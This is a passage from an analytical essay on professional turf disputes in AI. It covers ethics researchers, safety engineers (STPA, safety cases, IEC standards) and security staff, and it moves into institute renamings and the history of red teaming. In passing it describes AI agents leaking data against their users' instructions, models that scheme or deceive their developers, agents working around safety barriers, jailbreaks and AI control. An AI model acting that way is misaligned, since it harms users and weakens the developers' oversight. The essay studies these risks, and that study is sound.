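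Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile. They found that 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels without changing the network, the figure was still 52.9%. The network depends on a few prolific people however its members are labelled, and the divide between ethics and safety adds only about five percentage points.

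They also found that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0%. Ethics researchers seem to be loosely connected to each other as well as to safety researchers.

The co-authorship network cannot show whether the groups are rivals. Groups may rarely write papers together because their work is unrelated, as with heart surgeons and tax lawyers, or because they compete, as with two laboratories seeking the same grant. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence such as grant decisions, appointments and seats on advisory panels. The sample also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where a good deal of alignment research appears.

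Roytburg and Miller do identify two complaints that sound more like rivalry. Some ethicists object to which problems come first, saying that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers question whether ethicists' proposals can be carried out, complaining that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" gives them too little to build.

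### When they argue and when they cooperate

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's fields. Their collection runs to July 2025 and contains 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including some preprints from laboratories' websites. They used a language model to score nearly all of the papers on how directly they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two fields' ideas. They then used the scores to sort the papers into four forms of engagement.

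| Form of engagement | What it means | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Attacking or rejecting the other field's approach | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Not discussing the other field in any substance | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Placing the other field's concerns beside one's own without debating them | 1.4% | 2.7% |
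| Critical bridging | Working on a shared problem while being open about disagreements | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring also includes papers that had no reason to discuss them, such as one on making an image classifier resistant to noise. We can therefore infer little about hostility from the large middle of the table. The small categories are approximate too. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model, and the agreement rose after they read its reasons and changed some of their scores.

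Of the 163 papers that did engage, 32 were confrontational, and 26 of those came from ethics. Some argued that people who fear losing control of AI credit it with abilities that deployed systems often lack. That argument has become harder to defend, as have LeCun's doubts about language models. Others argued that talk of future extinction hides present harm.

The two sides engaged with each other most often over human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a model on people's preferences, and ethicists ask whose preferences these are and whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target. Work on these methods appeared in 38% of the confrontational papers and 25% of the bridging papers, but only 10% of the disengaged ones. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with resistance to attacks and similar technical robustness, and none of the confrontational or bridging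 papers did. This is roughly what one would expect from Abbott, since both groups have a plausible claim to decide what a model should value, but ethicists have no particular claim to robustness research and leave it alone.

Ethicists and safety researchers also share doubts about evidence. About three-quarters of the engaged papers in each field dealt with what tests and other safety claims can establish. Ethicists pointed out that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure, and safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect truthfulness inside a model might be detecting something as simple as the word "not".

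*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research on human subjects, such as interviews, surveys and experiments. The respondents agreed fairly well on how serious various AI risks were, and 77 of them identified with more than one research area. They differed more over evidence, with technical researchers seeing less advantage in studying people than social researchers did. Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less than any other group.

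Some of this is about money. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had planned a study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000, and lost the grant for it. Status also matters. A technical researcher avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. A doctoral student whose supervisor was interested in benchmarks planned to slip social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

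Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to bring the two fields together. Its participants are probably friendlier to each other than most people in the two fields. Even so, a governance researcher remarked that "the safety groups have money and presence". That is one person's impression, but it might help explain why ethicists write most of the confrontational papers, since a group that already has funding can ignore its critics.

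### What ethicists do inside companies

In companies, ethics staff have struggled mostly with product teams, and much less with alignment researchers. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics in eight technology companies, between February and July 2023. Some worked under the heading of "responsible AI" or "trust and safety"; the latter usually means dealing with abuse, fraud and harmful content on a platform. The interviewees measured whether products served some groups of users worse than others, built tools so that engineers could do the same, kept records of the company's models and reviewed products before release. Some of this work, such as red teaming, would be familiar to a safety team.

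The main weakness of ethics staff was that they owned no product. They often had to find a product team willing to work with them, and many relied on personal contacts to find one. One scientist recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because measuring it didn't disrupt anyone's schedule.

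Ahlawat and colleagues describe several turf wars. In one, an ethics team wanted to block some sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team saw the feature as a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. In other cases, product teams thought they knew their own systems best and made ethical decisions without asking ethics staff, who sometimes had to repair the results.

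Abbott would probably call this advisory jurisdiction, because the ethicists could comment but not decide. Several accepted this and thought product managers should make the final decision. Three arguments for changes tended to work: the law might require them, they would improve the product for users, or the company was already in a public crisis. A manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk and the product would suffer, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". The study's title refers to what remains, an ethics that covers little beyond compliance and product quality.

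Green (2021) had already argued in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that people in technology were fighting over what "ethics" means and who may define it. Companies had published principles and set up ethics boards, but the boards could not veto projects. The interviews suggest that hiring full-time staff did not change this much.

The jobs were also insecure. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost theirs before the study or soon after it. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies closed or sharply reduced their ethics and trust-and-safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Safety jobs have not always been secure either. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI had lost nearly half of one safety team by August 2024, according to a former researcher, and disbanded its mission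 alignment team in February 2026.

Companies that kept their AI ethics work often gave it another name. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website up to July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and most of those used it once. In 2024 the company's articles mentioned safety 687 times and ethics seven times. The word "ethics" appeared most often in an article announcing the appointment of a compliance officer, where it came from his previous job title at Uber.

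Counting words cannot show what OpenAI's staff were doing. An article about protecting children might describe work familiar to an ethicist without mentioning ethics. But the choice of words probably affects whom a company thinks of hiring. "Safety" and "risk" suggest engineers, evaluators and compliance staff, whereas "ethics" might suggest a philosopher or a sociologist.

"Responsible AI" has become the usual umbrella term in much of the industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who do this work, and treats fairness, privacy, accessibility and safety as parts of it. The review found that the work had become more professional and more routine since 2019, with companies using more toolkits, guidelines and documentation. Practitioners still lacked training and reliable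 support from their organisations, so ethics work seems to have gained procedures faster than authority. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which has a large responsible-AI programme, but their account of the obstacles is close to what Ahlawat and colleagues heard in 2023.

### Social workers ask for a place

Most ethicists have no licence to support their claim, but clinical social workers do. Yoo and colleagues, who teach and research social work at the University of Michigan, argue that social workers should hold decision-making jobs in AI because the technology is moving into crisis lines, welfare benefits and child protection, where social workers already deal with the consequences. The United States had 221,791 licensed clinical social workers in 2020, more than any other type of licensed behavioural health specialist. Developers of digital mental health tools often consult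 clinicians, according to reviews that Yoo and colleagues cite, but being consulted does not give clinicians the power to decide.

Their main example is the job of product manager. They compare its tasks with the nine competencies that American social-work degrees must teach, and argue that the training already covers much of the method, such as interviewing people and assessing their circumstances. The example is shrewd because product managers had the authority that the ethics staff of 2023 lacked. The social-work licence is less helpful, because it certifies that someone can work with clients, and a company may reasonably want evidence that the same person can run a software team.

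Registered clinicians have a firmer claim to safety work in England's health service. NHS England's standards require both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that uses it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration who is responsible for the system's safety documents. Yoo and colleagues cite no similar rule reserving product manager jobs for social workers, so they will have to persuade employers one at a time.

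## Why do safety engineers say AI safety has ignored their methods?

An English Clinical Safety Officer is responsible for documents that include a hazard log and a safety case, both of which come from safety engineering. The discipline took shape around the Second World War, when military operators noticed that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws, as Rismani, Shelby and colleagues recount in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). It has since spread to nuclear plants, airliners, railways and cars. Some safety engineers complain that AI researchers are reinventing the discipline and leaving out much of what safety engineers already know.

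### From hazard to safety case

Safety engineers start from possible harm and work back to the machine. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes both definitions from an international guide and describes the steps that follow.

Suppose a car can brake by itself. One hazard is that it fails to brake for a pedestrian, and another is that it brakes hard on an empty motorway with a lorry behind it. Engineers estimate the risk of each hazard and try to design it out. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and write down a *safety requirement*, for example that the car may brake at full force only when two different sensors agree. *Verification* means checking, by tests, analysis or mathematical proof, that the finished car meets the requirement.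 The safety case sets out why this evidence makes the car safe enough for a stated use. Somebody has to accept the risk that remains. In Britain that risk must usually be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Both require more rigorous engineering where the risk is higher. IEC 61508 sets four Safety Integrity Levels for functions that control hazards. For a function that runs continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

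Engineers can measure how often a valve or relay breaks. Software does not wear out, and it fails because of design mistakes that recur whenever the same conditions do. The standards therefore mostly prescribe stricter software development methods at each higher level, as Khlaaf explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023).

### A hazard analysis of a calendar agent

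Many accidents happen even though every component works. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding these by treating safety as a control problem. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts its steps to an AI agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the email about the new time reveals the appointment to colleagues.

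The analysis begins with *losses*, which are outcomes unacceptable to the people affected. Doshi and colleagues identify them by asking what each person values. The user could lose privacy, and the other people at the meeting could lose timely notice of a change. A hazard is a state of the system, such as having private details in a draft email, that can lead to one of these losses.

The next step in STPA is to diagram the *control structure*, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Here the user directs the agent, and the agent controls the calendar and the email account. The diagram would show a gap, since the user approves the new time but apparently not the wording of the email. The analyst then asks how each order could be an *unsafe control action*, using STPA's four standard ways. The table applies them to the agent's email, and its last two examples extend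 the case that Doshi and colleagues describe.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when it is needed | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The email mentions the user's medical appointment |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The email arrives after the meeting's old starting time |
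| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent emails three of the five people invited, then stops |

Doshi and colleagues derive a *constraint* from each unsafe action. Their two constraints are that no email may contain information that is private from its recipient, and that a change to an event must lead directly to one email to everyone attending. They want separate software to enforce these rules by checking each of the agent's actions before it happens, so that safety does not depend on the agent following them. The software would allow some actions automatically, block others, and require the user's permission for doubtful ones.

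Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a logical model of the system, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found ways for private data to leak, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This proof covers only the model, though, and depends on somebody having labelled the private data correctly. They deliberately chose a narrow agent, because precise requirements are hard to write for one that does everything.

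### What the engineers object to

The engineers' oldest complaint is that AI researchers study the model when accidents come from the system around it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016 with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Under the 2016 scheme this is a failure of safe exploration, where a system does harm while it is still learning. American accident investigators instead emphasised an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber. The human operator had been looking at a phone, and Uber's managers could check how operators behaved but "rarely did so".

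A Tesla driver died in Florida in 2016 when the car's Autopilot did not distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The driver could have braked at any moment, so in one sense the system had a working off switch. But he had come to rely on the automation, and the car did too little to keep his attention on the road.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University reached similar conclusions about a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. In October 2023 another car threw a pedestrian into its path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. In a 2024 analysis, Koopman drew lessons from both the vehicle's poor perception of the scene after the crash and the company's handling of the aftermath. He had earlier led the writing of UL 4600, a standard that requires a safety case for autonomous products such as self-driving cars.

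These cases show that the 2016 vocabulary was incomplete but not that it was wrong, because the cars' perception did fail and better perception might have saved lives. Raji and Dobbe also want researchers to base safety problems on real cases, which would help little with a catastrophe that has never happened. The engineers' own methods seem better suited to that than Raji and Dobbe's proposal, since hazard analysis exists partly to find accidents before they occur.

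The engineers also object to how AI researchers define safety. Heidy Khlaaf, in a paper written at the security company Trail of Bits, argues that "value alignment" is only a kind of system requirement, a statement of what people want a system to do. Safety engineers ask what harm could follow even if the system meets that requirement. Developers who treat alignment and safety as the same can call a system safe because it does what they intended.

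Dobbe similarly distinguishes reliability from safety in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report that 96 experts had published that January. A facial-recognition system can be extremely reliable and still help a government persecute people. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get fresh measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system of people, procedures and machines, not of a model alone.

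Khlaaf takes her distinction too far when she says that alignment should not count as part of safety, because a model that pursues the wrong goal can cause harm. Feakins and colleagues, also from the safety-engineering tradition, list deceptive alignment (where a model only appears to share its developers' aims) among the hazardous events that engineers should analyse. On that view, alignment specialists would be experts on one hazard among many.

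"Ignored" is also too strong now. The International AI Safety Report recommended system-safety approaches, as Dobbe acknowledges, though the report's summary omitted the recommendation. Several alignment researchers cite the engineering literature, and the more serious complaint today is that they have adopted its terms but not enough of its methods.

### From first impressions to frontier AI

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022 to find out what they thought of the engineers' methods. All 30 assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. The interviewer used the example of a new surgical technique to explain STPA, and that of a car tyre to explain an older method.

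In the older method, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system's functions and works out how each could fail. The analyst scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how easily it could escape detection, then multiplies the scores. This can mislead where rare disasters matter most, because a catastrophe with scores of 10, 1 and 4 gets the same result, 40, as a nuisance with scores of 2, 4 and 5.

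The interviewees liked the structure of both methods because their own companies had no common definition of risk and often no regular procedure. They thought FMEA did not cover the people around a system well enough, and that STPA covered them better but was harder to learn. Many doubted that either method would work on a model with no defined use. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new kind of person and change everyone else's incentives.

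That last remark explains part of the engineers' frustration better than any dispute over definitions does. But the study recorded first impressions from interviewees who were not experts in safety engineering. Each explanation took about five minutes, and the discussion of it took about ten. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the methods find real hazards.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, went further and carried out the analysis on a coding agent inside a company that trains frontier models. They based a generic company on public documents and assumed it had reasonable safeguards, including human review of code, monitoring and restricted access. They were most concerned that people could lose control of the company's code and infrastructure.

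One hazard they identify is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. In the control structure, a safety team oversees both the agent and the software engineers who use it, and can shut the agent down. A shutdown order is unsafe if it comes after the damage, and it can come too late without any fault in the model. A warning may wait in a queue, or the team may see the problem at once but lose time getting approval. OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare incident is an extreme example.

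Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. In one, they treated companies' published safety policies as a design, looked for missing parts, and found about 50 gaps. For instance, the policies described pausing or restricting a model but did not say who would do it. The companies may well have assigned someone internally, so the gaps show only what outsiders cannot verify.

The other method is to look for ways a sound arrangement decays through ordinary use. An agent's code becomes part of the codebase, which the agent later treats as the example to follow. Over months, the tests meant to catch the agent's mistakes may come to contain the same mistakes. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code, and then check whether the code does what the explanation says instead of judging the code independently.

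None of this would appear in a test of the model alone, which supports the engineers' case. But it is unconfirmed, because Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and did not estimate how likely or serious any of the hazards was. Different analysts would probably have drawn different diagrams. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines the danger of doing this by applying STPA to AI tools that help with hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved errors.

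### Do the methods transfer?

Failure rates are the hardest part of the tradition to apply to AI. Suppose someone wants to show, by testing alone, that a system meets the strictest level of IEC 61508. If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λt). The tester has to run the system long enough that, if its true rate were as high as one failure per 100 million hours, a clean record would have at most a 5% chance of occurring:

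t = −ln(0.05) ÷ 0.00000001 ≈ 300 million hours

For a single machine, this is about 34,000 years without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours. The same arithmetic applies to separate tests. If a model completes 3,000 tests without a dangerous failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails dangerously less than about once in 1,000 tests.

Unlike makers of reactors, AI developers can run many copies of their system. A million copies would accumulate 300 million hours in twelve and a half days. But those hours are evidence about the future only if future use resembles the test, and people constantly find new uses for a general-purpose model. Attackers also search deliberately for inputs that make it fail. Because the copies share the same weaknesses, a single new trick may work on all of them at once.

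Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours has to restart with each new version of the model, unless the developer can show that nothing relevant has changed. The count is also accurate only if somebody notices each failure. Before OpenAI found the Medicare incident in its records, the hours in which it happened would have looked failure-free.

Engineers cannot test ordinary software for 300 million hours either, as the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993, yet aircraft fly with it every day. They trust it largely because of how it was specified, written and checked. Khlaaf points out that this approach does not work for machine learning because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Established techniques such as formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, have no adequate equivalent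 for a large model. She adds that nobody can yet quantify the new kinds of failure well enough to say how much risk is tolerable.

Carlucci and colleagues took much the same view of loss of control. There is no agreed way to break such an event into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate how often one might occur, and no mature test of a model's tendency to cause one.

The objection that safety engineering methods do not transfer to AI is right about numerical targets for the model itself, but much weaker against the other methods. Hazard analysis needs no failure rate, and Carlucci and colleagues had to change STPA very little. Engineers can also put the safety function outside the model, in something simple enough to verify. If an agent tries something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and a separate barrier lets through one attempt in 10,000, the combined rate is one dangerous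 event in 10 million hours. For the Medicare agent, the barrier could have been a block on connections to outside computers.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, which is doubtful if the agent looks for ways round the barrier. Most accident models treat people and machines as fallible, but few allow for a component that works against its own safeguards. Barriers also work better for actions than for words, because a program can easily stop an agent from deleting a file but can't easily recognise subtly dangerous advice.

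The biggest remaining disagreement is about open-ended use. Khlaaf would borrow an idea from self-driving cars, the *operational design domain*, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on a city street in snow, and a model would likewise need a separate risk assessment for each use. Dobbe concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that people should often choose simpler models where lives are at stake. A hospital can follow that advice when it buys a diagnostic tool, but a company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't know all its uses in advance. It cannot wait for a complete list before it considers whether the model could help somebody make a weapon.

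### When AI laboratories took up safety cases

Safety cases partly solve this difficulty, because the developer chooses the argument for safety and bears the burden of proof. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Regulators set the goal and companies had to show how they met it, which suited technologies that changed faster than detailed rules could.

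Safety cases appealed to alignment researchers for the same reason. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, collected sixteen arguments that a developer might use, such as that people can monitor the system well enough. It rated each argument on how soon anyone could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024.

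Researchers at the institute then drafted examples. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an *inability* argument, in which a model is considered safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, in this case help with a serious cyberattack. Such an argument stops holding as models improve, and it would be hard to make for the agent that got into the Medicare portal. Developers of more capable systems have to argue that the model will not do harm or that people can stop it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is one attempt to do this.

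Safety engineers accept safety cases for frontier AI as a start but dispute whether they deserve to be called safety cases. Habli and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York, call the frontier work "significant and essential". But they say it focuses "upstream", on the dangerous capabilities of a model in isolation, while most existing safety cases focus "downstream", on a particular system in a particular place. They propose a single safety case with linked arguments about ethics, the wider system and the models inside it.

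Feakins, Habli and Morgan, also at York, are much harsher. They say a proper safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas the AI versions mostly come after training and argue that a finished model passed its tests. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer would likewise have to explain its choice of training data and methods. The three also found errors in how the AI safety cases were constructed. In the cyber template, for example, a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

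Their strongest argument is that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their record in nuclear power and aviation. That record doesn't support AI safety cases if they leave out most of what those industries do. York's researchers have studied safety cases for decades, so they are defending their own expertise, but the argument still holds.

The engineers' alternative is not yet much more solid. Feakins and colleagues sketch a case with two hazardous events, a model that assists with weapons of mass destruction and one that deceives its developers, and support it with published research. As an example of risk reduction, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. A rate per test is not the same as a rate per hour, but nobody in functional safety would normally call a rate near one in a hundred low for a catastrophic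 failure. The British rule about reasonable practicability also doesn't help much with human extinction, though they suggest it might, because almost no precaution is grossly out of proportion to a possible harm that is practically unlimited.

Evidence that safety cases work is also thin in the industries that invented them. Habli and colleagues concede that companies and regulators adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports the same worry among AI researchers, some of whom think that anyone told to argue that a system is safe will find an argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established engineering method for judging how much confidence a case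 deserves. This should help, but someone still has to be free to reject the case.

AI laboratories have taken over the safety case, which Abbott would call a treatment, from safety engineering without giving safety engineers any control over it. In the nuclear industry, a regulator reads the safety case and can reject it. At an AI company, the people who write the case may also judge it and want to release the model.

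### Standards for AI

The engineers have had more control over technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), published in January 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second of these is the external barrier described earlier. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements for companies.

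Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. The second part gives guidance, including on how security threats can affect safety, and the third gives worked examples. Committee voting on the third part closed on 11 April 2026, the latest stage ISO/IEC has recorded for it.

Since December 2024, carmakers have had their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, which extends the approach of ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles. It covers, for example, the data used to train a pedestrian detector. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional standard that ISO must review after three years.

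All these documents suit AI that does a known job in a known machine. In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues wrote that general-purpose AI had no established risk-management standard, and that even the newer system-safety standards would probably not be enough for it. The safety engineers' claim is therefore strongest where a model is used in a car or a factory, and weakest at the companies that train the models.

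## How far has AI safety become security work?

Security professionals are better established at those companies than safety engineers are. In the Medicare case, for instance, much of the work went to security staff. Governments have also turned toward security. Britain has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in October 2026 American cybersecurity agencies helped write guidance on AI agents that break their limits.

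### Thinking about an adversary

A security professional usually begins by asking what somebody might want to attack. For a company that has just trained a model, the most valuable *asset* is probably the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produced, because anyone who copies the file has the model. The *adversary* might be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee with a grudge. A *threat model* sets out which adversaries the company plans for, what they want and what they can do. A *vulnerability* is a weakness they could use, such as a storage account that hundreds of staff can open. If somebody uses it, the company's *response* is to cut off access, preserve the logs, work out what the intruder took and tell the people affected.

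Low failure rates offer less comfort here than they do in safety engineering. Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in 10,000. If such requests arrive by accident once a day, the first will get through after about 27 years on average. An attacker with a simple program might send 30,000 in an afternoon, and the chance that at least one succeeds is then:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95%

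Even this flatters the filter, because it treats the attempts as independent, and a competent attacker learns from each refusal.

Suppose an AI agent emails a company's customer records to a stranger. If a software fault mixed up two addresses, this is an accident. If the stranger hid an instruction in an invoice that the agent read, it is an attack. If the software worked and nobody interfered, but the agent sent the records because that was the quickest way to finish its job, even though its user had told it to keep them private, alignment specialists would call this misaligned behaviour. The damage is the same in each case, and the company may not know which it is dealing with for the first few hours.

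*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which deals with unintentional failures, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks, each with its own methods. Misaligned behaviour is hard to classify this way because the agent pursued a goal but no person meant any harm. Misuse is also hard to classify, as the paper acknowledges. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is an adversary, but the target is the public and the chatbot may be working normally.

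*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) distinguishes safety work, which starts from harmful consequences, from security work, which protects particular parts or properties of a system, sometimes with less attention to the eventual harm. This difference helps explain why people disagree about *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. If a jailbreak makes a model explain something available in any library, a safety specialist may see little harm in it, but a security specialist sees a safeguard that failed. The paper also describes security as often necessary for safety. For example, alignment training is of little use if an intruder can steal the model and retrain it to behave differently.

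The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats AI safety and security in one framework. It adds accountability to the traditional aims of computer security and describes safety as keeping a system's behaviour aligned with human values and ethics. Cisco sells security products, so a framework that covers ethics as well as network protection also widens its market.

Security professionals already have a category that might cover a misaligned agent, the *insider*, meaning a trusted person who abuses legitimate access. Alignment researchers who work on "AI control" similarly assume that a model may be working against its developers, and they design checks that should hold even if it is. The comparison helps in deciding what an agent may access. It is less helpful once an agent has misbehaved, because a company can dismiss a dishonest employee, whereas every copy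 of a model shares the same tendencies and retraining may only hide them.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasts this with the institute's original remit, which included social harms.

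Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. So the government had kept the subject but separated it from the body that tests the most capable models. This was a real loss for ethicists, because governments deal most directly with the companies through those tests.

Much else stayed the same. The government announced only one new team, to research criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Misalignment also stayed in the remit, so alignment specialists lost much less from the change than ethicists did. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and a few months later the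 institute's researchers published their sketch of an alignment safety case based on debate.

Critics worried more about the institute's partners. AI Now, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national-security uses of AI. It argued that these uses carry their own security risks because the models have vulnerabilities. An institute that helps defence departments adopt AI might also find it harder to publish unfavourable findings about the technology, though this is a possibility rather than a documented case.

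The American institute dropped "safety" from its name without adopting "security". On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would be industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

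The word "demonstrable" could exclude much alignment research, which is largely about failures that have not happened yet. Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and kept testing models. Its task list supports Carvao's view that its priorities changed, but it also supports MacKenzie's view of continuity where the daily work is concerned.

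By October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order had directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. In these documents the phrase means ordinary AI.

### What "red teaming" has come to mean

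Red teaming grew out of war games, which Prussian officers played in the early nineteenth century. During the Cold War, the American military had a "red team" play the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts that after intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth to teach officers to challenge assumptions and argue the contrary case. Such a red team might tell a general that the whole plan rests on a mistake.

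Computer security borrowed the term "red team" for specialists who play the attacker against their own organisation or a client. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) cites a distinction between red teaming and *penetration testing*. Penetration testers search a computer system for weaknesses, while red teamers first model an adversary and then look for the vulnerabilities that matter to that adversary.

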